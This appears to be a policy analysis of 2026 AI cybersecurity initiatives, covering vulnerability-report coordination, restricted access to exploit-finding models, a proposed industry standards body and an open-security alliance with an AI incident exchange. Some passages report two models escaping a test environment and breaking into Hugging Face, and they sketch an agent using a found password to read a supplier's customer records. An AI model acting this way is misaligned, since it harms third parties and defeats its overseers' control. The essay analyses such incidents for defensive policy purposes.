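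The largest figures come from Varun Badhwar, chief executive of Endor Labs. He told Cybersecurity Dive that one month after the announcement of Project Glasswing, researchers had found more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 open-source projects. About 6,000 of them were serious, and Glasswing's partners had found another 10,000 serious ones. He said only 5 percent had been fixed. In the Linux Foundation's launch announcement, however, Badhwar applied a similar percentage to "thousands of validated" flaws, which suggests a smaller total. Endor Labs is a founding member of Akrites and sells security products, so it benefits if people take the backlog seriously. Still, Torvalds and the OpenSSL team, who receive vulnerability reports, describe the same pressure.

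Akrites is meant to put one organisation between the people who find flaws and the people who maintain the code. Francis Perron (2026), who directs its response team, confirmed on a public security mailing list that the process has four steps:

1. **Intake.** Finders send their reports to Akrites instead of each contacting the maintainer.
2. **Deduplication and validation.** The team merges reports of the same flaw and checks that the flaw is real.
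3. **Remediation.** Engineers prepare a patch, if possible with the project's maintainers involved from an early stage.
4. **Synchronised disclosure.** Akrites uses the project's existing reporting process and coordinates the release of the fix. Companies that package Linux for users can get the patch shortly beforehand, so that they have time to test it.

Perron wrote that Akrites will, by default, have a patch ready before it discloses anything, with exceptions for projects that work differently. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will take over as what the founders call a "maintainer of last resort".

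Christopher Robinson, Akrites's chief technology officer, described its platform in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026). The platform builds on VINCE, a system that Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2020 for coordinating vulnerability reports. Akrites has added language models that look for duplicate reports and draft patches, and it plans to release the finished platform as open source. Robinson expected the platform to start accepting automated reports in September. By mid-August, he had already received thousands of reports and estimated that 30 percent were duplicates.

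That estimate suggests how much coordination alone can achieve. If 30 percent of OpenSSL's 70 monthly messages were duplicates, removing them would leave 49, still more than five times the old number. The rest of the relief has to come from people who check reports and write patches.

Members supply those people. According to Poireault, each must provide between one and ten engineers and pay a fee in one of three tiers, Associate, General or Premier. The founders' letter, Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, has a looser requirement. Participants can contribute engineers, work on fixes themselves, or pay for engineers to do it. Under the stricter requirement, the 19 founders would provide between 19 and 190 engineers. If those engineers split Badhwar's 6,000 serious open-source flaws evenly, each would handle roughly 30 to 320. This estimate is very rough,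 because Akrites will handle only critical software and maintainers will fix many flaws without it, but it shows why the number of engineers matters.

Confidentiality is the most disputed part of the design. Akrites argues in the letter that each additional party that knows about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. Publishing a patch is also risky because attackers can use AI to work backwards from it to the flaw. The founders therefore say they will judge their success by how many systems have installed the patches, not by how many patches they have published.

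Jonathan Corbet, editor of the Linux news site LWN.net, doubts that such secrecy still makes sense. He argued after the launch that a flaw a language model can find is not really secret, and that treating it as secret may only delay the fix. His objection is strongest for flaws that anyone can find with a public model. It is weaker when only a restricted model has found the flaw, because attackers may not be able to repeat the search for some months. The developers know best how far their restricted models are ahead of public ones, so they could help Akrites judge how long a flaw is likely to stay hidden.

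### What the grants pay for

The $12.5 million in grants made in March 2026, three months before Akrites began, went to the same problem. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) manage the money. The Linux Foundation said it would help maintainers sort reports by whether they are real and how urgent they are, and would provide security tools that fit the way each project already works. The announcement contained no itemised budget.

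Alpha-Omega's earlier grants have paid for security audits and for experts to work inside open-source projects. Mark Ryland of Amazon Web Services credited it with enabling fixes to critical vulnerabilities across Node.js and PyPI, which are central to software written in JavaScript and Python. When the new grants were announced, Alpha-Omega had made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million in total, so $12.5 million is a large addition. But it is a small sum for bringing AI security help to hundreds of thousands of projects, as Alpha-Omega's co-founder Michael Winser described. Split among even 100,000 projects, it would come to $125 each. The money can pay for shared tools or for close attention to a few projects, but not for an engineer in every project that needs one.

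Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools are causing for security teams. He put more weight on the people at OpenSSF who could help overworked maintainers process reports. Since Alpha-Omega also helped fund Akrites, the AI companies' money may be reaching the repair effort both through that fund and through their membership.

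### Which tasks need several rivals in one body

Rival developers have the best reason to meet when misuse moves from one service to another, because they have to combine their data and act at about the same time. The case for joint membership is weaker for other tasks.

A researcher who discovers a jailbreak can report it to each developer separately, and a developer could do the same for its competitors. The Forum adds convenience, because one joint agreement replaces the 15 that six companies would need to cover every pair. The joint agreement also gives every member the same rules on confidentiality and use. This is a substantial simplification, but a neutral organisation could achieve much of it through a separate contract with each company.

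A developer can usually warn those who need to know about an unreleased capability without telling its competitors. If it finds that its new model is unusually good at breaking into banks, for example, it needs to tell the banks and the government. Competitors would benefit from the warning too, since they may have to prepare safeguards for similar models. But a developer's unreleased capabilities are among its most valuable commercial secrets, so it has a strong reason to say as little as possible. The Forum says its members may share information about such capabilities and that they have done so, but it doesn't describe a case.

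Developers can lend their models without cooperating with rivals. Anthropic chose the participants in Glasswing, and OpenAI runs Patch the Planet with its own models. Donors can also give separately, but a common fund spares maintainers from applying to each company.

Two researchers who use models from different companies may find the same flaw, and Akrites can catch the duplicate before it reaches the maintainer only if both reports go through a shared intake. The more finders use that intake, the better it works. If a large developer stayed out and its customers kept writing to maintainers directly, part of the flood of reports would continue. This is a good reason to connect every major developer to Akrites, but each could submit reports without seeing its rivals' reports.

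The repair work depends much less on frontier developers. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI are four of the 19 founders, so if each founder gave the same number of engineers, about four in five engineers would come from other organisations. Quincy Castro, the chief information security officer of Chainguard, told Poireault that banks with access to frontier models had found vulnerabilities they were not equipped to fix.

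Other organisations have started similar work without a frontier developer leading it. Poireault lists IBM and Red Hat's Project Lightwell, Chainguard's Athena, and an alliance set up in June by FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for the financial sector. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme that is to include a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse could receive findings from each developer separately. But companies might share less with a government that could penalise them, which is the difficulty the Forum describes.

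Even when a task requires several developers to work together, they do not have to govern the body that organises it. The Forum's members could exchange the same warnings under a board with independent directors, and Akrites could use reports from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without giving either company a vote.

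## The case that a few companies gain control over access and rules

A company can attach conditions to help that others need. For this reason, some people see growing control when the same companies appear in several initiatives. Their argument works even if every company acts in good faith.

Suppose a developer trains a model that finds software flaws much faster than any model on sale. Because attackers could misuse it, the developer gives access only to fifty organisations it trusts. Those fifty learn to work with such models months before anyone else. When an industry body later wants guidance on using them, it asks the developer and its fifty partners, and they recommend what they already do. A rival with different methods must change them or explain to its customers why it doesn't meet the standard. Each step is sensible, but together they turn the developer's technical advantage into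 influence over how other companies work.

The argument is that a few companies could gain control in three ways: by choosing who gets a restricted model, by writing rules that competitors have to meet, and by using a place in one body to gain influence in another. Developers already choose who gets their restricted models. The most ambitious rule-writing body is still a plan, and the best evidence that influence spreads between bodies comes from research on mobile phone standards.

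### Who chose the Glasswing partners, and what they received

Anthropic chose the 11 outside companies and organisations that launched Project Glasswing with it in April 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic said the partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target worldwide. It invited open-source maintainers to apply for access but described no such process for companies, and it mentioned no outside review of its choices.

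More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received the same model, Claude Mythos Preview, and could use it to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic didn't publish their names.

If Anthropic had divided the full $100 million in usage credits equally among the roughly 50 initial participants, each would have had about $2 million. After that they would pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

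Early access to the model may have been worth more to partners than the credits. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before the public heard of it. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. Until then, a partner could search its own products for flaws with a tool that most of its competitors couldn't buy.

Anthropic restricted access because the same skill is useful to both attackers and defenders. It said at launch that models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws. In June it added that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. A filter that blocks every request to attack a system would also block the people whose job is to test that system.

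Outside evidence from April partly supports this. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks and exploit flaws on its own, but had shown this only against small, weakly defended targets. That finding is less alarming than Anthropic's description but compatible with it, because finding a flaw in source code is a different task from breaking into an actively defended network.

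### How access widened

Anthropic was more open about its criteria when it added about 150 organisations in June. These organisations came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

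In August, Anthropic began to offer the results of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, without offering the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that people who receive only a finished patch cannot try to steer the model towards an attack, as they could if they were able to type anything into it. Customers on Anthropic's enterprise plans could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, and other security companies were to build the model into their own products in the same way. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software.

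Since October, organisations and individuals have been able to apply for access themselves. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and the lowest is open to independent researchers and open-source maintainers. The company aims to decide on their applications within two days. The price has also fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest version at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68 percent less than the planned price of Mythos Preview.

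The record fits the safety explanation better, because a company that restricted its model mainly to make it scarce and expensive would have had little reason to do any of this. But Anthropic decided when each group got access. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 had them through Glasswing at the time.

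### What exclusion cost

Security firms outside the first group faced competitors with a better tool, Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco had access to it as launch partners. If one of them and a smaller firm outside the group had both tested the same bank's software in May 2026, only the launch partner could have used the model, and the bank would have had good reason to hire that partner again.

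ABI Research, a technology research company, accepts that giving the model to the largest vendors first was practical, because they could deal with the most damaging threats. But it objects that the approach entrenches existing advantages and widens differences in market power. Simulint's *Would Palo Alto Exist in a Glasswing World?* raises a similar concern about newer companies. Palo Alto Networks was once a start-up, but a start-up today might never catch up with established vendors that receive each new model first.

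The exclusion also changes what security firms can sell. According to *Project Glasswing*, by the research and advisory company Forrester, finding bugs no longer sets a firm apart, and firms that price security tests as if it did will lose revenue. Forrester expects even many vendors outside the initial group to rely heavily on Anthropic, at least until another developer has an equally capable model.

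The October rules show how this dependence can affect small firms. A small testing firm can qualify for the middle tier, which covers offensive testing, with one recognised proof of its work, such as a recent credit for discovering a flaw. Without one, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, publish information about its services and supply evidence of recent work for a client. A start-up founded six months ago would therefore qualify only if it already had a recognised proof of its work.

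Approval for a tier covers only a firm's own systems, so the firm needs separate approval for each service or product it offers customers. Its staff may run the model and give customers results they have reviewed, but Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic decides what security firms may build on a model that also powers its own security product, Claude Security. It has safety reasons for each of these rules, but the rules would look much the same if it wanted to protect that product from competition.

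A small operator, such as a town's water company, probably lost less. It writes little software, so it benefits mainly when its suppliers find and fix flaws. If Microsoft repairs Windows with the help of Mythos, the water company gets the repair without using the model. Techvera, an IT services company, points out that this indirect benefit is limited, because most of the suppliers that mid-sized organisations depend on are too small to be Glasswing partners, and better code from large vendors does not fix a customer's badly configured systems.

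The Linux Foundation, a launch partner, shared the concern about concentration. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, it insisted that the best security tools must not end up with "the few with the cash and the headcount". It saw Glasswing as a way to give those tools to maintainers who could never have paid for them. The programme did narrow the gap between large companies and the open-source volunteers who received access, but it also widened the gap between a partner like CrowdStrike and a smaller competitor.

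### OpenAI's programme and the government's veto

OpenAI, like Anthropic, supplies such models. It began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April it opened the programme to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to Tarre's (2026) *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that refuses fewer security requests.

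Anthropic invited organisations to join its programme, while OpenAI let people apply to its own and checked who they were. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets defensive tools, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since become more alike in how they restrict access. AppSec Santa (2026), a security site, cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI tightened access on 30 April, after criticising Anthropic for limiting Mythos. AlgeriaTech reported that by the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI had three tiers and required applicants for the middle one to submit credentials and describe what they planned to do. Anthropic loosened access in October by opening its own tiers to applications.

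Security firms depend less on Anthropic because OpenAI also supplies a cybersecurity model. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic lists 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2, 61.7 percent for the previous version and 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. The comparison is rough because each developer's score comes from its own set of tasks. Still, it suggests that a firm Anthropic turns away can find a model about as good as Anthropic's previous version, though well behind the newest. OpenAI's model is less useful to a firm that lacks credentials, because OpenAI asks for them too.

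The US government can also overrule both companies. In mid-June 2026, it barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The ban applied wherever those people were and included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic responded by blocking both models for everyone.

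Late that month, the Commerce Department let about 100 US organisations regain access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. Meanwhile, the US government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

These events suggest that the government, and not only the developer, can decide who may defend themselves with a model. But they didn't help excluded organisations. While the ban lasted, a foreign hospital or utility could not use the two models even if Anthropic had approved it. The government's rules were also no clearer than Anthropic's. In August, ARI (2026), an advocacy group with its own plan for federal AI rules, wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

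### A standards body planned by three competitors

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI matters more to critics of concentration than any single access programme. Control over a restricted model lasts only until others build comparable models, but a company that helps write the rules can keep its influence much longer.

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, publicly proposed a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, as an alternative to a new federal agency. The body would test the most powerful AI systems before release. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, Hassabis said he expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power.

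Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published plans of their own. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, all three men wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single body to set standards, certify that companies meet them and restrict access. They disagreed about how much power the federal government should have.

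On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. Private talks had already begun, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days after Amodei's call, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea. That confirmation and Hassabis's proposal are on the record, but nearly everything about the body's design comes from unnamed sources in The Information's 24 September report. Other outlets that describe the design mostly repeat that report.

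According to those sources, the Standards Authority would set rules for testing, incident reports and auditors, and would turn developers' existing voluntary promises into specific practices. The working group had not settled whether the body should test models itself. 李 reports that some members want to add their own tests to those of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre, but that nobody has decided how the two would divide the work.

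The group was also discussing candidates for its top posts. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. 李 adds that the group had not yet formally contacted everyone on its list.

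Such appointments matter because the Standards Authority would certify the auditors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) asks in its headline who chooses the watchdogs. The audited companies founded and fund the Authority, so an auditor who needs its licence has a reason to be lenient with them. Christiano would bring unusual expertise to the post, but a critic could fairly object to an adviser who also sits on the board of a foundation tied to one of the founding companies.

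### Why FINRA can enforce its rules

FINRA gets its power from the law. A US brokerage that deals with the public must generally join, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. An expelled firm usually has to stop doing business with the public. By contrast, the reports about the Standards Authority mention no legal duty to join. Without one, a developer that refused could keep releasing models, and one that broke the rules might suffer only damage to its reputation.

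The law also protects the firms that FINRA regulates. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the commission and then to a federal court. FINRA's rules also may not burden competition more than the purposes of securities law require.

A private AI body would have no such supervisor. A small developer that thought a testing rule unfair would have to complain to the organisation that wrote it, which three larger competitors would have founded. Industry funding matters much less to the comparison, because FINRA also gets most of its money from member fees.

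Without a basis in law, the Standards Authority could not force a rival to do anything, which makes a takeover of the industry less likely. But its standards could become hard to avoid if others adopted them. If large banks agreed to buy AI only from developers with a certified audit, for example, a rival would have to meet the standard or lose those customers. The founders would then have much of FINRA's influence without the public checks that FINRA is subject to.

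### Who decides what counts as "frontier"

According to 李, the Standards Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The founders would therefore shape both the rules and the list of companies subject to them.

A low threshold for requiring evaluations would hurt small developers. Suppose a full evaluation cost $10 million per model. Google could easily afford that, but a start-up with $50 million would spend a fifth of its money on evaluating one model. Under a high threshold, only the largest companies would have to pay, so a large company that wanted to burden smaller competitors would favour a low one.

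The unnamed sources expect Meta and many developers of open models to fall outside the first round, so the rules would at first mostly bind the companies that wrote them. This is a strong argument against the claim that the founders want to burden their rivals.

The first members could adopt rules that open-weight developers are unable to follow. For example, a rule might require every developer to be able to cut off a dangerous user within an hour. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could comply because people mostly use their models through services that the companies run, but a developer that publishes its model's parameters could not, because users run their own copies. If the first members adopted such a rule before any open-weight developer had a vote, one that joined later would have to change how it releases models in order to comply. 李 reports that some people in the industry already fear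 that the body will make it difficult for open-model developers to take part in setting standards.

The most forceful public critic is Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, Gomez wrote on 13 September that nobody disputed the need for guardrails, and that people disagreed about who should draft the rules, who could take part and whom the rules would serve. Cohere competes with all three founders, so it has a commercial interest in the answers, but the questions are good and the published plans don't settle them.

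Other critics doubt that companies can police themselves. Stan notes that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, was also critical. 李 cites an unnamed person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and who suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation without solving the underlying problem. If that is right, the Standards Authority would be weak and control very little.

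The founders' best defence is that they asked for public oversight first. ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. 李, citing anonymous sources, reports that the White House's draft order for a joint public-private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

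If this account is accurate, two of the business leaders with most reason to distrust a body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic helped to defeat the version that a government would have supervised. The account also makes it unlikely that the founders had long planned to take private control of the rules. They could still have been seeking an advantage, because large companies can benefit from public regulation if they have more influence over it than smaller ones do. Whatever the founders originally wanted, the body now proposed has no outside supervisor.

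### From one body into the next

A company with seats in several bodies may gain more from them together than from each one separately. Its engineers learn at one group's meetings what other firms want and which objections they will raise, and can use that knowledge to draft a proposal that passes easily in another group.

The best-known test of this idea is *Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008), a study of companies in the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), the international organisation that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks. Many of these companies also belonged to smaller private alliances and industry consortia, and Leiponen examined whether those memberships helped them in 3GPP's committees.

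The study used panel data, which follow the same firms over time. In the working-paper version, Leiponen found that firms in outside technical consortia contributed significantly more to new specifications in 3GPP. A firm that became central in the committees could then gain further influence through change requests, formal proposals to alter a specification that others are already working on. Leiponen concluded that the leading firms built up a set of connections with their peers rather than looking for the one best place to cooperate, and that these connections gave them more opportunities to shape the standard.

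Later work on the same industry supports this. Delcamp and Leiponen (2012), in *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia*, examined the membership of 32 wireless consortia between 2000 and 2005. Firms that met in these groups were significantly more likely to cite each other's patents in later patents essential to the third-generation network standard. Bar and Leiponen (2014), in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, argue that companies contribute to standards partly to improve their position in the network of cooperating firms.

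None of these studies assigned firms to consortia at random. A company that has decided to invest heavily in a new technology may join more outside groups and submit more proposals without the first causing the second. Panel data help control for differences between firms that stay constant, such as nationality, but not for a change of strategy during the study period. The results are good evidence that outside membership and influence are correlated, but weaker evidence that one causes the other.

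Some of the same connections exist in AI security. The founders of the Standards Authority also founded the Frontier Model Forum, where they have worked together since 2023. CoSAI, which Google put together, is a member of the MOSAIC coalition. Project Glasswing may also contribute to standards. When Anthropic launched the programme, it said it would work with leading security organisations on recommendations, possibly including standards for regulated industries, and invited other AI companies to help "set the standards for the industry". It also suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for this work, which would reduce Anthropic's influence.

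The wireless findings apply only partly to AI security. Phone makers had to follow 3GPP's specifications because a phone that ignored them could not connect to the network, so influence in its committees was worth a lot of money. A software company can ignore CoSAI's guidance and its products will still work. Wireless firms also had one central organisation where they could use what they had learned elsewhere. AI security does not yet have one, though the Standards Authority could become one if customers or governments began to require its certificates.

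Microsoft's position is harder to explain on this theory. It is the only organisation on all six founding lists, so if membership alone brought power over rules, it would be the first company expected to help plan the Standards Authority. Yet no report names it among the companies doing so. Cohere helped to found CoSAI and now complains that others are writing the rules without it. The three companies named as planners each build their own leading model, which suggests that technical strength matters more than the number of bodies a company has joined.

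## The case for an open alliance

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide who may use their strongest cybersecurity models, and in June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic's decisions. The Open Secure AI Alliance wants defenders to have models and tools that no supplier can withdraw.

When the alliance launched on 27 July 2026, NVIDIA wrote that the defences protecting infrastructure could depend either on "a few opaque systems" or on tools that any defender can study and change. Its reasons for favouring open tools are mostly practical. A security team that can read a tool's code can check what it does and repair it without waiting for the supplier. A bank that runs a model on its own machines can train it on records of past attacks without sending those records, which may contain passwords and customer data, to another company. And if many organisations run their own defences, one supplier's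 failure doesn't leave them all unprotected.

The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) adds an economic reason. Customers who can adapt a model themselves depend less on a single provider, and more companies can compete to sell them services. Both the Linux Foundation and NVIDIA also want to keep closed models. NVIDIA wrote that defenders need both kinds so they can choose the right one for each job.

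The US government's June ban supports the alliance's case because even approved defenders lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An organisation running a downloaded model would have kept its access.

Open tools can also fail together, because a flaw in an open library exposes all of the companies that build on it, and there may be thousands. Those companies can at least repair the flaw themselves if someone has the time. Akrites exists to solve the problem of finding that time.

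### The Hugging Face intrusion

At its launch, the alliance's main example was an incident only days old. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Hugging Face's engineers reported that safety filters limited how much US companies' models could help them investigate the intrusion, according to Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. NVIDIA says this was because the closed tools could not tell attackers from defenders. That is plausible, because the record of an attack contains the attacker's commands, and a request to explain them can look like a request for help using them. The engineers instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. The model helped them analyse more than 17,000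 actions and contain the intrusion.

The incident doesn't quite support the Linux Foundation's conclusion that Hugging Face could deal with the attack only because it had open models. A closed model could have done the same work if its developer had already approved Hugging Face as a legitimate defender. OpenAI and Anthropic now take applications for such access, but a company would have to apply before anyone attacked it. Even the two days that Anthropic allows for its simplest applications are a long wait with an intruder on the network.

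Running an open model also takes preparation. An organization has to download it, learn to use it and have enough powerful chips. Hugging Face, whose business includes hosting models, had the staff and machines. A town's water company probably has neither, so it would need to hire a security firm and would then depend on it.

The case for open models also depends on the task. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to read logs, and an attacker gains little from a model that is good at that. A model that finds new flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders also have to repair the flaws they find. If the repair backlog is anywhere near as large as Varun Badhwar of Endor Labs estimated, releasing the strongest flaw-finding model to everyone would give attackers many unrepaired flaws to exploit. The incident is therefore good evidence for using open models in investigations, but much weaker evidence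 for publishing the weights of a model like Mythos Preview.

The alliance's members accept that openness has risks. The Linux Foundation acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions can be hard to trace. Gene Moody of the security company Action1 told Muncaster that anyone with enough skill can remove the safeguards from a model running on their own machine. NVIDIA replies that closed models carry risks too. The intrusion is an example, since closed models carried it out. Still, a developer can retrain a closed model or cut off its users, but it can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

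Keeping a model closed mainly delays the spread of its capabilities until other developers catch up. Much of the disagreement is about whether that delay justifies leaving defenders dependent on a few suppliers in the meantime.

### The software around the model

Many of the alliance's tools are useful whichever model a company chooses. They are part of the harness, the software around a model that lets it see information, use tools and take actions. A harness can stop an agent from doing damage even if the model makes a bad decision.

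If an AI agent tries to delete a customer database, SPIFFE/SPIRE, to which HPE contributes, can verify cryptographically which agent is making the request. Cedar, Amazon's language for writing permissions, can check the request against a rule that only administrators may delete data. NVIDIA's OpenShell can block the action, and Uber's ADR can reconstruct the events that led to it. If the data were deleted anyway, Kanister, from the data-protection company Veeam, could help restore it. NVIDIA listed most of these tools among members' contributions in early August.

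Several of the alliance's tools are older than the alliance, such as Cedar, which Amazon published in 2023. So far, the alliance has collected more existing tools than it has created new ones, though a collection can be valuable if the tools work together. Okta, for instance, is showing how agents inside OpenShell can connect securely to companies' applications.

Some members also argue that defenders don't always need the largest models. CrowdStrike adapted one of NVIDIA's small Nemotron models to write search queries for investigators, and reported 96 percent accuracy in its own tests. That result is encouraging for a narrow task, but it is weak evidence that small models can find flaws or handle an unfamiliar attack.

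### From 37 founders to more than 120 members

The Linux Foundation's launch-day post confirms the count of 37 founders, which also fits Muncaster's "nearly 40".

The Open Secure AI Alliance passed 120 members within eight days and then almost stopped growing. Joining probably required little, since more than 80 organisations joined so quickly. The alliance invites members to contribute tools or research, work on shared standards and "help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators".

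That last activity was important from the start because the Trump administration was considering restrictions on open-weight models. Days before the launch, the Linux Foundation, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and others had published a letter urging policymakers to encourage such models. The launch posts repeated the request, and the Linux Foundation also warned against treating all distillation as misappropriation. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many new AI security initiatives are trying to set standards before governments regulate.

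### How the incident exchange would work

The alliance's most ambitious proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting security incidents and near misses caused by AI agents. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The foundation published the draft for public comment on 4 August.

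The draft calls for participation from AI developers, companies that use their models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

Members would report an agent that enters another organisation's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no right to. They would also report certain near misses. The operator would have to report an incident regardless of intent, even if a model broke into a real company because it mistook the company for part of a simulation.

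To see how the deadlines work, suppose a software company finds on a Monday that its testing agent has logged in to a supplier's server with a password it came across and has read customer records. The company saves the prompts, the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it used. It warns the supplier as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data, so the company tells them by Thursday. By Friday, four business days after the discovery, it sends SAFE a confidential first report. Within 30 days it publishes a preliminary account of the facts, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it, and within 90 days it gives an update on repairs.

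SAFE would analyse incident reports for recurring failures. If several members' agents had misused passwords left in configuration files, for example, it could publish a test that other companies could run on their own agents, or a rule for detecting the same behaviour. The drafters want SAFE to be governed independently, with no single vendor controlling the findings, and to use the same process for open and closed models.

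Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and compared an agent's harness to a flight recorder. These are different parts of aviation safety. NASA's system mainly collects voluntary reports of near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, while accident investigators, who have legal powers to obtain evidence, use flight recorders.

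People report to NASA because reporting protects them. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* points out that NASA, not the aviation regulator, holds the data and removes identities before reports enter the database. Reporters also receive immunity from some enforcement action. That protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and an agent breaking into another company's servers is more like an accident or a crime than a near miss in the air.

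SAFE has no formal safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that report. In the example, the supplier might sue the software company and demand its report as evidence. The company's lawyers would probably advise it to write as little as possible, and SAFE would then lose the details it most needs.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries, lists enforcement and reporters' anonymity among seven basic design choices. SAFE offers confidentiality, but its drafters say it is meant for learning, not enforcement. A member that didn't report an incident would probably risk little beyond its reputation. Julien Soriano of NVIDIA told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But NVIDIA helped write the draft, and the developers behind July's best-known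 incidents had not joined the alliance.

### An exchange without the largest developers

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were still missing from NVIDIA's list of members in late October. Muncaster found no clear reason for their absence at the launch. Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic refused to join, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the danger that people would misuse open-weight models. It doesn't quote Amodei or name a source, so its explanation is unconfirmed.

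General opposition to openness would not explain all three absences. Google publishes its own open-weight models. HotHardware reports that Sam Altman publicly supported the July letter on open weights, even though OpenAI at first held off signing it. All three companies also work with NVIDIA in Akrites.

The alliance's politics may be a bigger obstacle. Its launch statement warned that restrictions on open models would concentrate power in "a few closed providers", and a company that sells closed models would find that awkward to endorse. Microsoft and Amazon could join more easily because they earn money from cloud computing whichever model a customer runs. Google also has a large cloud business, so the alliance's politics explain its absence less well than the other two absences.

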